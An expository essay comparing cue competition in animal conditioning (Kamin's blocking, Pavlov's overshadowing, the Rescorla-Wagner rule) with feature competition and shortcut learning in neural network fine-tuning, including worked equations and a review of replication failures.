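# Overshadowing and blocking in animal learning as models of feature competition in neural network fine-tuning

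## What a conditioning experiment and a fine-tuning run have in common

In overshadowing and blocking, an animal learns less about a signal, or responds less to it, because another signal was present during training. In overshadowing, the two signals appear together from the start, and the stronger one weakens the response to the other. In blocking, the animal already knows that one signal predicts an event, such as food, before a second signal is added, and the second signal is the one affected. Psychologists call such effects cue competition. Artificial neural networks seem to behave similarly. When several properties of the training data all predict the right answer, a network often comes to rely on some of them and neglects the rest. The similarity is especially relevant to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on a smaller and more specific dataset, because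 such datasets often contain accidental regularities.

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), the psychologist Leon Kamin described the standard animal case. Rats heard a white noise that ended in a brief electric shock, until the noise alone made them stop pressing a bar for food. Kamin then added a light to the noise, and the shock followed as before. When he presented the light by itself, these rats kept pressing almost normally, whereas rats that had not first been trained on the noise alone nearly stopped.

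In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to classify texts, including film reviews and financial statements. They inserted a stray item into training texts from only one class, so that both a text's meaning and the item indicated its class. The item was a date, a country name, or an HTML tag like those left by careless copying from a web page. In one experiment, they used a single date as the item, then added dates to all 25,000 test texts, regardless of class. A model trained with dates only in class 0 assigned 24,686 of the texts to class 0, and one trained with dates only in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1. The base model had split the texts 14,003 to 10,997.

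Both experiments test what a learner picks up about each of two signals when either would be enough to predict what comes next. Kamin asked, "Are all elements of the CS effectively conditioned?", where CS stands for conditioned stimulus, the signal. The comparison is imperfect because his rats had learned about the noise before the light arrived, while the language models met the dates and the meaning in the same batch of data, which is closer to overshadowing. Kamin's first phase would correspond to the models learning that a review's meaning goes with a particular label, which is different from knowing what the review means, as they arguably did beforehand.

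### The vocabulary of conditioning

A cue is a stimulus that can predict an outcome, such as food or shock. A trial is one presentation of a cue, with or without the outcome, and a compound is two or more cues presented together. Experimenters write cues as letters and the outcome as a plus sign, so A+ means that the outcome follows cue A, and AX+ means that it follows A and X presented together. X? marks a test, in which X appears alone and the experimenter measures the response. Kamin's procedure is A+, then AX+, then X?, where A is the noise and X is the light. X is the target cue, the one being tested, and A is the competing cue.

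Theories of conditioning give each cue an associative strength, V, which represents how strongly the cue predicts the outcome. Researchers can't observe V directly, so they infer it from behavior. Kamin inferred it from how much bar-pressing fell while the cue was on. Such an inference can be wrong, because a weak response may mean that the animal learned little or that it learned but did not show it. *Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014) includes both possibilities in its definition of cue competition, in which the relation between cue and outcome is "poorly learned or poorly expressed" because another predictor was present. Many theories also add the strengths of all the cues present on a trial to get a single prediction. The best known of them, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, changes each cue's strength according to the gap between that prediction and the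 outcome.

Cues differ in how fast animals learn about them. Salience is the part of this difference that comes from physical properties, such as loudness or brightness, and associability is the part that comes from the animal's past experience with the cue. Usage varies. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, call both parts salience and write the total as

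α = φ + ε,

where φ is the unacquired part and ε the part due to experience. They also point out that even φ depends on the animal as well as the stimulus, because a bright light does little for an animal with damaged eyes.

### The vocabulary of network training

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In a classifier the last step produces a logit for each possible answer, which is a raw score that a further function converts into a probability. With two answers, the difference between their logits equals the logarithm of the odds between them:

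log(p₁ / p₂) = z₁ − z₂.

The loss is a number that measures how far the output lies from the target, the answer that the training data supply. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

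Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights. Some methods change all of them, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Mateos Salles and colleagues studied, freezes them and trains a small set of added weights.

A feature is a property of the input that a network can use, such as the language of a passage, its sentiment, or the presence of a tag. Researchers also use the word for a pattern of activity inside the network that tracks such a property. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes input features by two quantities. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract and use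 the feature, regardless of its predictivity.

### Which terms correspond

| Conditioning | Fine-tuning | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Input feature | Doubtful: the experimenter picks an animal's cues, while a network builds its own features |
| Outcome | Training target | Good for a single label, looser for a longer text |
| Trial | Training example | Good, though one weight update usually draws on many examples |
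| Salience | Availability | Doubtful: availability also reflects earlier training |
| Summed prediction | Logit | Close in a linear model, doubtful in a deep one |
| Test trial (X?) | Held-out evaluation | Good where X can appear without A, doubtful elsewhere |

The comparison depends mostly on the match between cue and feature, and that match is shaky. Kamin chose his cues, could switch the noise and the light on separately, and knew that rats could learn about either one alone. A language model receives a string of text whose features are not known in advance, and the researcher decides how to divide it into "the tag" and "the meaning". Hermann and colleagues avoid this difficulty by constructing their data. They start from two hidden numbers, z_s and z_c, set how often the sign of each agrees with the label y, and then mix the two into an input. The predictivity of feature i is the probability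 that y = sign(z_i). Because they construct the features themselves, they know them in advance, as Kamin knew his cues.

Looking inside the network is of limited help. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that an automatically generated label for an internal feature can describe real content yet fail to predict how the feature responds to the same content in another language or script. A feature labeled "deception" might therefore detect deception mainly in English. Training also alters the features themselves, whereas a light in a conditioning chamber stays equally bright whether or not the rat learns anything about it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that image-classification networks suppressed features they did not use for the task, sometimes even features that predicted the class label perfectly.

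This contrast is somewhat too sharp, because an animal may not divide up the stimuli as the experimenter does. Boddez and colleagues describe configural theories, according to which a rat treats noise and light presented together as one new stimulus rather than as two cues. The mismatch is still worse for networks, because the experimenter has less independent knowledge of what the network treats as a single cue.

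Availability corresponds most closely to salience when the experimenter sets it directly. Hermann and colleagues do this either by multiplying a feature's contribution to the input by a constant, much like turning up the volume of a tone, or by passing the feature through extra random layers that make it harder to recover. In a pretrained model, some features are already easy to extract because of pretraining, not because an experimenter made them so. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites earlier work by Lovering and colleagues in which a feature's extractability after pretraining, together with the evidence in the fine-tuning data, predicted its influence on the model's decisions. This kind of extractability combines φ and ε, which conditioning theory keeps separate. Availability estimated from a trained network isn't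 a pure measure of salience either, because it can vary with predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that making a misleading feature agree with the true label more often raised its measured availability.

The logit matches the summed prediction well in a linear model, where it is a weighted sum of the input features. Each feature that is present adds its own share, just as each cue adds its V. In a deep network, the effect of one feature can depend on which others are present, and there may be no unique way to divide the logit among them. Classifiers also usually compute their error from the probability rather than the logit, so even in the linear case the error is usually not simply "outcome minus summed prediction".

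Targets pose a milder problem for the comparison. A shock is a single event, but a model can learn the same judgement from targets in different formats. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares three formats for sorting prompts into safe and unsafe: a label read from the larger of two logits, a verdict the model writes as text, and a written verdict followed by a reason. In the last format, the loss also covers the words of the reason, so the outcome becomes a sequence of small outcomes, and a feature may predict some of them better than others.

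Tests raise a less obvious problem. The project reported in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, partly the work of an automated research system at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, fine-tuned a small language model to tell Spanish computer code from English prose. Language and content each predicted the label perfectly. On Spanish prose and English code, which the model had not seen in training, its answers followed the language. This looks like X?, but neither feature ever appears alone, because every passage is in some language and every passage either is code or is not. The test sets the two features against each other and yields a difference between two strengths. Add the same amount to both strengths and the predicted result stays the same, as the write-up itself notes. So the experiment shows which feature wins. It cannot show whether the model learned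 less about code than it would have learned from data in which language was no help, and that comparison is what defines overshadowing. (The author is also frank about the project's rigour, putting the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%.)

Inserted items are easier to handle because an experimenter can leave them out. Mateos Salles and colleagues tested their models on both clean texts and texts with the item inserted, and their training conditions included one with no insertions. Comparing clean-text accuracy across those conditions comes much closer to the animal test.

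### A finding, a model or a design

Three things might carry over from animal conditioning experiments to fine-tuning: a finding, such as blocking; a formal model, meaning an equation for how associative strength changes; and an experimental design, meaning the sequence of training phases, controls and tests. We can infer little about the other two from evidence that one carries over.

Only experiments on networks can show that a finding from animals also holds for networks, in part because the animal results are less consistent than their reputation suggests. Boddez and colleagues list demonstrations of blocking in snails, honeybees, goldfish, rats and humans, but Sosa and Treviño describe 15 experiments by Maes and colleagues, on mice and several strains of rat, that failed to produce it. Since blocking can appear in one rat laboratory and not in another, it may not occur in a language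 model. Finding it there would also not reveal its cause. Boddez and colleagues describe rival explanations of blocking. In some, the link between the added cue and the outcome fails to form, while in others the subject reasons that the added cue is redundant. A network might show blocking for either reason, or for one with no counterpart in animals.

A formal model of conditioning applies to a network when its equation describes how a specific quantity in the network changes. Showing this requires a derivation and a check that its assumptions hold for that network. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) identifies associative strength with the memory of a linear-attention layer, a component that stores associations while the network reads its input, and proves that one version of this layer follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025)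 starts from the same rule but treats associative strength as the probability that a language model bases its output on a given type of context, which is a much looser use of the rule. Neither mapping describes the slow change of weights during fine-tuning, and Qiao explicitly excludes it. Qiao also labels each claim as derived or measured, because a consequence of the algebra is not evidence about what trained networks do. Findings from Hermann and colleagues support this caution. Their linear models showed little bias toward the more available feature, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce one.

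Using the design of a conditioning experiment requires fewer assumptions than using a theory of conditioning. One can train a network on A+, then on AX+, and test X without assuming that networks show blocking or that any such theory describes them. The result is informative even if the network learns X in full. The experimenter does have to show that the first phase taught the network to use A, that the network can learn X when X is the only useful feature, and that the test separates X from A. The control is just as important. Kamin insisted that to attribute a rat's failure to respond to the light to its earlier noise training, he had to show that rats without that training do respond to it.

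Some parts of these experiments are easier with networks. An experimenter can give identical copies of a pretrained model different training histories, then test each copy on thousands of texts without changing its weights. Kamin's rats, by contrast, learned from every test that presented the light without the shock, and he based his comparisons on the first test trial alone.

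## Overshadowing and blocking: what the animal experiments show

A weak response to a cue counts as overshadowing or blocking only if it is weaker than the response in a control group, and each effect needs its own control. The table shows both designs and a related effect called relative validity. In relative validity experiments, X always appears with a partner cue, and the groups differ in how well the partners predict the outcome. B is another cue, and a minus sign means no outcome follows.

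| Effect | Treated group | Control group | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing | AX+, then X? | X+ equally often, then X? | Whether A was present |
| Blocking | A+, then AX+, then X? | AX+, then X?, often with B+ first | Earlier training on A |
| Relative validity | AX+ and BX−, then X? | AX and BX, each with the outcome half the time, then X? | Whether A and B predict the outcome |

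The control animals in a blocking experiment can receive B+ in the first phase and AX+ in the second. If they were trained on X+ alone, a weaker response to X in the blocking group could be due to overshadowing, in which the presence of A during training can weaken the response to X. Training them on AX+ alone would remove this difference between the groups but give the control animals fewer outcomes overall, so the B+ trials are added to equalize the number.

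### Pavlov's dogs and Kamin's rats

The term "overshadow" goes back to the English translation of Pavlov's *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927). His laboratory taught dogs to salivate to compounds of stimuli and then tested the parts separately. One dog felt a touch and a cold object on its skin together, followed by acid in its mouth. Another heard a muffled tuning fork while three electric lamps shone in front of it, and received food. The cold alone and the lamps alone had no effect, although either could easily become an effective signal when paired with the outcome on its own. In later compounds of two tones, equally loud tones worked equally well when tested alone, but when one was much fainter, the faint one had very little effect. Pavlov reported that overshadowing appeared however many times the outcome had followed the compound.

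Kamin was not sure that these results were due to overshadowing alone. According to summaries of the Russian records, some of the dogs had learned about the stronger stimulus in earlier experiments, which would make the results at least partly due to blocking. He therefore repeated the test with rats that had no such earlier training.

His measure was the suppression ratio,

ratio = D / (P + D),

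where D is the number of times a rat presses the bar during the three-minute cue, and P is the number of presses in the three minutes before it. A rat that ignores the cue presses equally often in both periods and scores .50. A rat that stops pressing altogether scores 0, so a low ratio means strong fear of the cue. Each figure below is the median of a group of 8 to 20 rats.

After 16 compound trials with a light and an 80-decibel noise, the rats feared both, with suppression ratios of .05 to the light and .25 to the noise. Kamin then lowered the noise to 50 decibels and gave eight compound trials. The ratios were .03 to the light and .42 to the noise, although other rats readily learned to fear the same faint noise when it was their only cue.

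Overshadowing also depended on the strength of the shock. When Kamin raised it from 1 to 4 milliamperes, rats trained on the same compound showed almost complete fear of both the light and the faint noise. He suggested that overshadowing depends on how quickly the animal learns about each cue. With the mild shock, rats trained on the light alone reached full suppression by the fifth trial, before rats trained on the faint noise alone had learned much. With the strong shock, every cue took effect within a few trials. On this view, overshadowing is blocking within a single phase, because the rat first learns that the light predicts the shock, and this blocks learning about the noise.

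For blocking itself, Kamin used the 80-decibel noise and the mild shock, and tested the light.

| Training, with shock on every trial | Ratio to the light |
|---|---|
| 8 noise and light | .05 |
| 16 noise, then 8 noise and light | .45 |
| 8 noise and light, then 16 noise | .25 |
| 24 noise | .44 |

The first two rows are the basic comparison. The third group had the same trials as the blocked group but in the opposite order, and it was clearly more afraid of the light. It was less afraid than the first group, which Kamin attributed to the four days between its last compound trial and the test. Blocking also occurred when he swapped the roles of the noise and the light.

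In a companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin varied the amount of training. Four noise trials instead of 16 produced only a partial block, with a ratio of .26. Tripling the compound trials to 24 did not weaken the block, and the ratio stayed at .45. The block disappeared when he repeatedly presented the noise without shock before the compound phase, until the rats no longer feared it. Blocking therefore depended on whether the noise still predicted the shock when the light was introduced.

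The most influential result was unblocking, in which a change in the outcome restores learning about the added cue. Kamin gave rats 16 noise trials with the mild shock, then raised the shock to 4 milliamperes for the compound trials. Their suppression ratio to the light was .14, compared with .45 when the shock stayed mild. Rats that received the strong shock in both phases scored .36, which did not differ significantly from the standard blocked group, so the strong shock was not enough by itself. A second, unexpected shock five seconds after the usual one also helped rats learn about the light. Kamin concluded that an animal forms an association only if the outcome surprises it, so rats do not learn about the light when the noise already predicts the shock.

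One of his experiments fits this account less well. Shock followed the noise and light together but never the noise alone, so only the light signaled which trials would end in shock. Rats with no earlier training learned the difference within 16 trials, and the light alone then gave a ratio of .13. Rats that had first learned to fear the noise showed no sign of telling the two kinds of trial apart in 16 trials, and no fear of the light at the test. The light was not redundant for these rats, and the missing shocks should have surprised them. More trials might have changed the result, but earlier learning can evidently hold back learning about a new cue for a while, even when that cue is the only reliable one.

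### Other reasons for a weak response

The simplest alternative explanation is that the animal has rarely met the cue together with the outcome, and so has had little chance to learn about it. Kamin's basic comparison excludes this, because both groups had eight pairings of light and shock. Yet the blocked rats scored almost the same as rats that had never seen the light before the test (.45 and .44), so it is unclear whether those eight pairings left any trace.

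Kamin answered it with a more sensitive test. He paired the light with shock four times and measured how fast the rats learned, instead of presenting the light once without shock. Blocked rats averaged .28 over the four trials, and rats new to the light averaged .38, so the blocked rats had learned something. A third group had seen the light on only one compound trial, and it also averaged .28. All the measurable learning had therefore happened on the first compound trial. The rats had also noticed the light on that trial. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 when the light first joined the noise, before any shock could have affected it. This ruled out Kamin's original idea that the noise kept the rats from noticing the light.

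Another possible explanation is generalisation decrement, the loss of response that occurs when a test stimulus differs from the training stimulus. A rat trained on noise and light together may respond less to the noise alone because it hasn't encountered the noise without the light. The problem is worst in overshadowing experiments, because only the control animals are tested on the same stimulus they were trained on. Blocking experiments largely avoid it, since both groups go from AX in training to X at test. A language model fine-tuned only on tagged texts undergoes a similar change when the researcher removes the tag, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that the tag interfered with learning.

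The American psychologist Clark Hull had explained overshadowing in this way in 1943. Kamin gave two arguments against this explanation. First, during the initial training, before any change of stimulus, rats learned faster when the 80-decibel noise was added to the light than with the light alone, but adding the 50-decibel noise made no difference. Second, when the rats trained on the light and the faint noise were then trained with the faint noise alone, they learned no faster than beginners. They should have had some head start if they had learned about the noise and merely failed to recognise it at the test. Generalisation decrement did occur in these experiments, since removing one part of a trained compound weakened suppression about as much as adding a part did, but the loss seems too small to account for a ratio of .42.

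Relative validity also leaves the animal responding weakly to X, but its cause differs from that of overshadowing or blocking. Boddez and colleagues define it as the case in which the outcome follows X in the presence of A but not in the presence of B. In Allan Wagner and colleagues' classic 1968 experiments, X always appeared in a compound, and the outcome followed it half the time in both groups. Animals responded less to X when A and B distinguished the trials with an outcome from those without one. The groups were alike in exposure and generalisation decrement, so neither explains the difference. Relative validity also differs from overshadowing because in overshadowing A and X predict the outcome equally well. A network that neglects a feature because another agrees with the label more often is therefore closer to relative validity than to overshadowing.

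### When the effects shrink, vanish or reverse

Kamin called blocking "robust, and easily reproducible". Almost fifty years later, Maes, Boddez and colleagues published the 15 failed experiments mentioned earlier in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (2016). Fourteen followed published procedures closely, and the last exactly repeated a published study, using a large sample. The paper includes every animal blocking study that its senior author, Tom Beckers, had run or supervised since 2004, except two early failures whose details could not be recovered. Selective publication is therefore unlikely to explain the run of failures, though it may explain why the earlier literature looked so consistent.

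In their first four experiments, mice learned to poke their noses into a hole for food, and a cue that predicted shock should have made them stop. The treated mice received A+ and the controls B+, then both received AX+. Two experiments leaned slightly towards blocking, but none came near statistical significance, even though the researchers estimated that each had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as those in similar published studies.

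Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that these results should not have surprised anyone. In his view, current theories already hold that blocking depends on experimental conditions, and they specify some of those conditions. The condition at issue was whether A and X stimulate the same sense, as two sounds do, or different senses, as a sound and a light do. Ten of the 15 experiments used cues from the same sense, where Soto considered a failure unremarkable. Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*.

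Soto's condition can't fully explain the failures, because it doesn't account for five of them, including all four mouse experiments, which paired a light with a tone. Using two sounds doesn't always prevent blocking either. In *Reasoning Rats*, Beckers, Miller and colleagues (2006) obtained very strong blocking in some groups with a tone or buzzer-like sound as A and a train of clicks as X. The cues' sensory modality may still matter, but a theory that predicts failures in general doesn't necessarily predict these particular ones.

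The spacing of trials also matters, though its effect can depend on whether the animal controls when trials start. Kang, Reverte and colleagues (2021), in *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues from adverse learning conditions*, gave rats ten-second cues with pauses of about ten seconds between trials. Half the rats could start each trial by poking into a hole. Each of the others received the same cues and rewards as a partner rat but had no control over them. Only the rats that started their own trials showed blocking. The same sequence of events can therefore produce blocking in one animal and not in another, which no theory based on the sequence alone can explain.

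Overshadowing varies too. Schmidt and De Houwer, in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, list studies of rats in which it shrank with longer training, longer cues, shorter gaps between trials, or a less reliable relation between cue and outcome. The effect of longer training contradicts Pavlov's statement that the number of pairings made no difference. It also matters for fine-tuning, because a researcher who tests a model after one pass through the data might reach the opposite conclusion from one who tests it after ten.

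A delay between cue and outcome can also weaken overshadowing. In *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity as a determinant of overshadowing*, Alcalá, Ogallar and colleagues (2023) had people play a space game in which certain sounds warned of a mothership, and players would lose points unless they took shelter. If the ship appeared as soon as the sound ended, players sheltered less for a sound they had learned as part of a compound than for one they had learned alone. With a five-second gap, they sheltered equally for both. *Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure* (2023), by some of the same researchers, reports five experiments in which people watched rapid streams of shapes and pictures and then judged how closely a shape and a picture were related. Most of the experiments found overshadowing and an effect of delay, but the delay did not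 change the overshadowing as expected in any of them.

Sometimes the opposite of overshadowing occurs, and animals respond more to X after AX+ than after X+. This is called potentiation. Alcalá and colleagues cite cases from fear conditioning, taste aversion and learning to act for a reward, often with a delay before the outcome. They treat overshadowing and potentiation as two ends of one scale, with no interaction between the cues in the middle. Blocking has a similar counterpart in some experiments, where people who had to respond under time pressure relied more on the supposedly blocked cue than on its control.

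The best-known exceptions to overshadowing and blocking come from experiments on finding a place. A rat that has learned where food lies in a rectangular box can use the shape of the box, such as a long wall to the left of a short one, or a landmark in the correct corner. Shape alone can't identify that corner, because the diagonally opposite one has the same shape. The landmark is therefore the better predictor and ought to block or overshadow learning about the shape. In a 2004 experiment by Wall and colleagues, rats first learned in a square box that a landmark marked the food, then trained in a rectangular box with the same landmark. When the experimenters removed the landmark, these rats chose the two corners with the correct shape as often as rats without the earlier landmark training. In a triangular water tank, a beacon even improved rats' learning of the tank's shape.

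Some researchers took this as evidence that the brain learns geometry in a separate system that does not compete with other cues. Miller and Shettleworth, in *Learning About Environmental Geometry* (2007), showed that competition could produce the same results if one took into account that the rat chooses where to go. In their model, the probability of visiting a corner L depends on its share of the total associative strength:

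P_L = V_L / ΣV,

where V_L is the summed strength of the cues in that corner and ΣV the total over all corners. The strength of a single cue E then changes by

ΔV_E = α(λ − V_L)P_L,

with one such term for every corner where E is present. Here α is the salience of the cue, and λ is 1 in the corner with food and 0 elsewhere. The landmark competes with the shape through V_L, which shrinks the change in strength. But it also draws the rat to the correct corner, which raises P_L there and pairs the shape with food more often. The two influences can cancel out, or the second can win, which looks like potentiation.

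This calls for caution in comparisons with networks. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher fixes the examples beforehand. In reinforcement learning, where a model receives rewards for its own outputs, its current behavior affects what it trains on next. A feature expected to suppress learning about another might then increase the model's training on it instead.

### Whether rats block by reasoning

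Some theories treat blocking as a matter of reasoning, which would make ignoring X a sensible conclusion. If A and X both caused shock, together they should cause a stronger shock than A does alone. The shock after AX is no stronger than the shock after A, so X does not cause it. The animal has grounds for this conclusion only if the effects of A and X add up and a stronger shock would have been possible and noticeable.

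Beckers and colleagues tested both conditions in rats. Each of their three experiments used 72 rats in six groups, and the controls received B+ where the treated rats received A+. The researchers measured blocking as d, the difference between treated and control rats divided by the variation within groups. A d of 0 means no blocking, and a d above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

In the first experiment, some rats began by learning that two other cues, C and D, each predicted a shock, and that both together predicted the same shock, so the effects of the two cues did not add up. Other rats received the same number of shocks without this demonstration. All the rats then went through ordinary blocking training with A and X. Blocking was strong in the rats without the demonstration (d = 1.53 in one condition and 2.48 in another) and close to zero in the rats that had received it (d =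 −0.07).

A further experiment tested whether blocking depends on the training shock being weaker than the strongest shock the rats had felt. Before blocking training, rats received shocks of two strengths with no cues. When training used the stronger shock, there was no blocking (d = 0.01). When it used the weaker one, blocking was strong (d about 1.4). The absolute strength of the shock can't explain the difference, because two of the conditions used the same 0.75-milliampere shock during training and differed only in whether the rats had previously felt a stronger one.

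The remaining experiment supported the idea less well. C and D together predicted a stronger shock than either did alone, which should have encouraged the rats to assume that causes add up. But blocking was no greater than in a condition where the rats never met those cues both separately and together. Beckers and colleagues offered a possible explanation, though only after seeing the result: rats may assume additivity by default, so confirming it changes little.

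Defenders of associative theory have a reply to the first experiment. Training in which C, D and CD all predict the same shock may teach an animal to treat a compound as a single new stimulus instead of the sum of its parts. The animal would then treat AX as separate from A, and earlier training on A would not interfere with learning about X. Livesey and Boakes had proposed this for similar findings in people. Beckers and colleagues objected that rats which saw AX as a new whole should also respond less to X alone, yet the control rats in that condition responded to X as strongly as the other controls. This explanation also does not cover the shock-ceiling experiment, whose first phase involved no compounds. For that experiment, Beckers and colleagues simulated a standard associative model, which predicted more blocking with the stronger shock, the opposite of the result. They conceded that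 someone might still devise an associative model that fits.

Blocking strengthens gradually with training, which is easier to explain by association than by reasoning. In Beckers and colleagues' laboratory, strong blocking took at least 12 trials with A alone, while eight gave a weak effect and four almost none. Kamin similarly found only partial blocking after four trials. An animal that only had to notice that A causes shock would perhaps need fewer trials. Beckers and colleagues thought that associative and reasoning processes might both contribute.

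Two of the 15 failures to find blocking that Maes and colleagues reported came from rats trained with a procedure very similar to earlier successful ones, including the one in *Reasoning Rats*. Both were part of a larger experiment that also tested the effect of non-additive training, but an experiment can't show that such training removes blocking if the ordinary procedure doesn't produce it. Until researchers can produce blocking more reliably, the evidence that it depends on reasoning in rats comes from a small number of experiments.

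The evidence that reasoning causes overshadowing and blocking is stronger in people. Schmidt and De Houwer asked volunteers to press keys to identify the colours of words and shapes. Without the volunteers being told, certain words and shapes usually appeared in certain colours. The volunteers' faster responses showed that they had learned these regularities, but there was no overshadowing or blocking. Both effects appeared when the instructions told people to look for the regularities. Deliberate thought seems to have produced the competition in this task, though this does not show that it does so in rats.

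### What a missing effect in a network would mean

Finding that a network learned X in full despite earlier training on A would not by itself refute the comparison with animals, because rats sometimes do the same. The researcher might have trained the network too little on A, as when Kamin stopped after four noise trials. The training target might have changed between phases, as the shock did in the unblocking experiment. Or the test might have come so late that an early effect had faded. Some conditions that matter to animals, such as the pause between trials, have no obvious equivalent when a network learns from shuffled batches, so it is unclear how to replicate the animal experiments fairly.

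If researchers can blame every failure on the conditions, the comparison predicts nothing. Someone who expects blocking in a fine-tuned model should therefore state beforehand how much training on A it requires, which target must stay the same, and when the effect should be visible. A failure under those conditions would count against that prediction, and repeated failures across models and tasks would count against the comparison.

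## Shared prediction error: the Rescorla-Wagner rule and gradient descent

To say in advance how much blocking to expect, a researcher needs a rule that turns a training history into numbers. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, supplied one by turning Kamin's notion of surprise into a quantity. On each trial, the associative strength of every cue i that is present changes by

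ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV).

Here λ is the greatest associative strength the outcome can support, or 0 if there is no outcome, and ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. α_i is the cue's salience, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The expression in brackets is the prediction error. Gluck (2007) explains in *Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Error Correction in Classical Conditioning* that in earlier theories, an animal learned about each cue independently. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, all the cues present share one error, so the more strongly one cue already predicts the outcome, the less error remains for the others to learn from.

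### A worked example

With λ = 1, β = 1, α_A = 0.4, α_X = 0.2 and both cues starting at zero, the error on the first AX+ trial is 1, so A rises to 0.4 and X to 0.2. Their combined prediction is now 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.4 for the next trial, when A gains 0.16 and X gains 0.08. Each trial leaves 40% of the previous error, and the strengths level off at 0.667 for A and 0.333 for X. Overshadowing is the difference between X's final strength here and the value of 1 it would have approached with X+ training alone.

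Since both cues always gain or lose in proportion to their salience, one formula gives the strength of X after enough AX+ trials:

V_X(end) = V_X(start) + [α_X / (α_A + α_X)] × [λ − V_A(start) − V_X(start)].

The fraction here is one third, so X receives a third of the error present when the compound phase begins. Five A+ trials raise A to 0.922 and leave an error of 0.078. This earlier training blocks X, which can't rise above 0.026 however many AX+ trials follow, compared with 0.333 without it.

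| Before the AX+ trials | A at start | X at start | A at end | X at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Five A+ trials | 0.922 | 0 | 0.974 | 0.026 |
| A signals that no outcome will come | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A+ and X+ on separate trials | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Several of Kamin's results fit these calculations. In the blocked case, X makes 60% of its small total gain on the first compound trial, and Kamin's blocked rats did all their measurable learning about the light on that trial. Unblocking also follows, because if λ doubles when X arrives, as it might with a stronger shock, X ends at 0.359 instead of 0.026.

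Kamin's account of overshadowing fits the rule less easily. He thought a strong shock removed overshadowing because the rats learned faster, but β doesn't appear in the formula for the final strength, so faster learning alone would leave the split between the cues unchanged. The strong shock would have to work by raising λ, so that a third of λ might be enough to frighten a rat. As Dawson (2008) points out in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, the rule also can't explain why long training sometimes eliminates overshadowing, or why potentiation occurs.

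The third row of the table shows superconditioning, in which a competing cue helps the target cue, X, instead of hindering it. A cue gets a negative strength when it is present and an expected outcome doesn't occur. Suppose the outcome follows cue B alone but not A and B together. On the AB trials, the outcome predicted from B doesn't arrive, and the negative error pushes A's strength below zero. If A later appears with X and the outcome does follow, the outcome is more surprising than if A had been new. With A at −0.5, the error is 1.5 and X ends at 0.5, which is 50% higher than without the earlier training. The same reasoning suggests that a language model would learn more about a feature if the feature paired with it had previously counted against the target output.

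The last row shows overexpectation. A and X each predict the whole outcome, so together they predict twice what occurs, and the error is −1. Both therefore lose strength even though the outcome follows every trial, and A loses more because it is more salient. *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter on conditioning, compares this to a barista who gets a dollar from each of two regular customers. When they come in together and leave one dollar between them, she lowers her expectation of both. The prediction is surprising, but experiments support it. Dawson cites demonstrations in rats, with fear and food conditioning, and in pigeons pecking at a lit key.

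### The same rule in engineering

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published essentially the same rule in 1960, as a way of training electronic networks. Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, credit Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto with recognizing the identity in 1981. The simplest network to which it applies has a single layer of weights and gives the output

ŷ = Σ w_i x_i,

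where x_i is 1 if cue i is present and 0 if it is absent. Let the loss be half the squared error, L = ½(y − ŷ)². Its slope with respect to one weight is

∂L/∂w_i = −(y − ŷ) x_i,

so a gradient descent step changes that weight by

Δw_i = η (y − ŷ) x_i.

This is the Widrow-Hoff rule, or delta rule. Replacing w_i with V_i and y with λ gives the Rescorla-Wagner rule for any cue that is present, with a learning rate of η in place of α_iβ. An absent cue has x_i = 0, so its weight stays the same. The equivalence is algebraic, so it holds for a linear network whether or not the rule accurately describes how animals learn.

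Differences in input strength act as differences in salience. Suppose that cue i, when present, has the value s_i instead of 1. Its contribution to the output is V_i = w_i s_i, which changes on each step by η s_i² (y − ŷ), so α_iβ = η s_i². Doubling the strength of an input therefore makes it four times as salient. In the worked example, A would be twice as salient as X if its input were only 1.41 times as strong.

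Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, would prefer to do without α. They argue that a stimulus is salient when it stands out from its context, which is partly what the learning rule is supposed to explain, so setting α to fit an overshadowing result risks circularity. This objection is weak when the researcher sets the input strengths and can calculate α beforehand, but stronger for a pretrained language model, where a researcher might call a feature salient only because the model came to rely on it.

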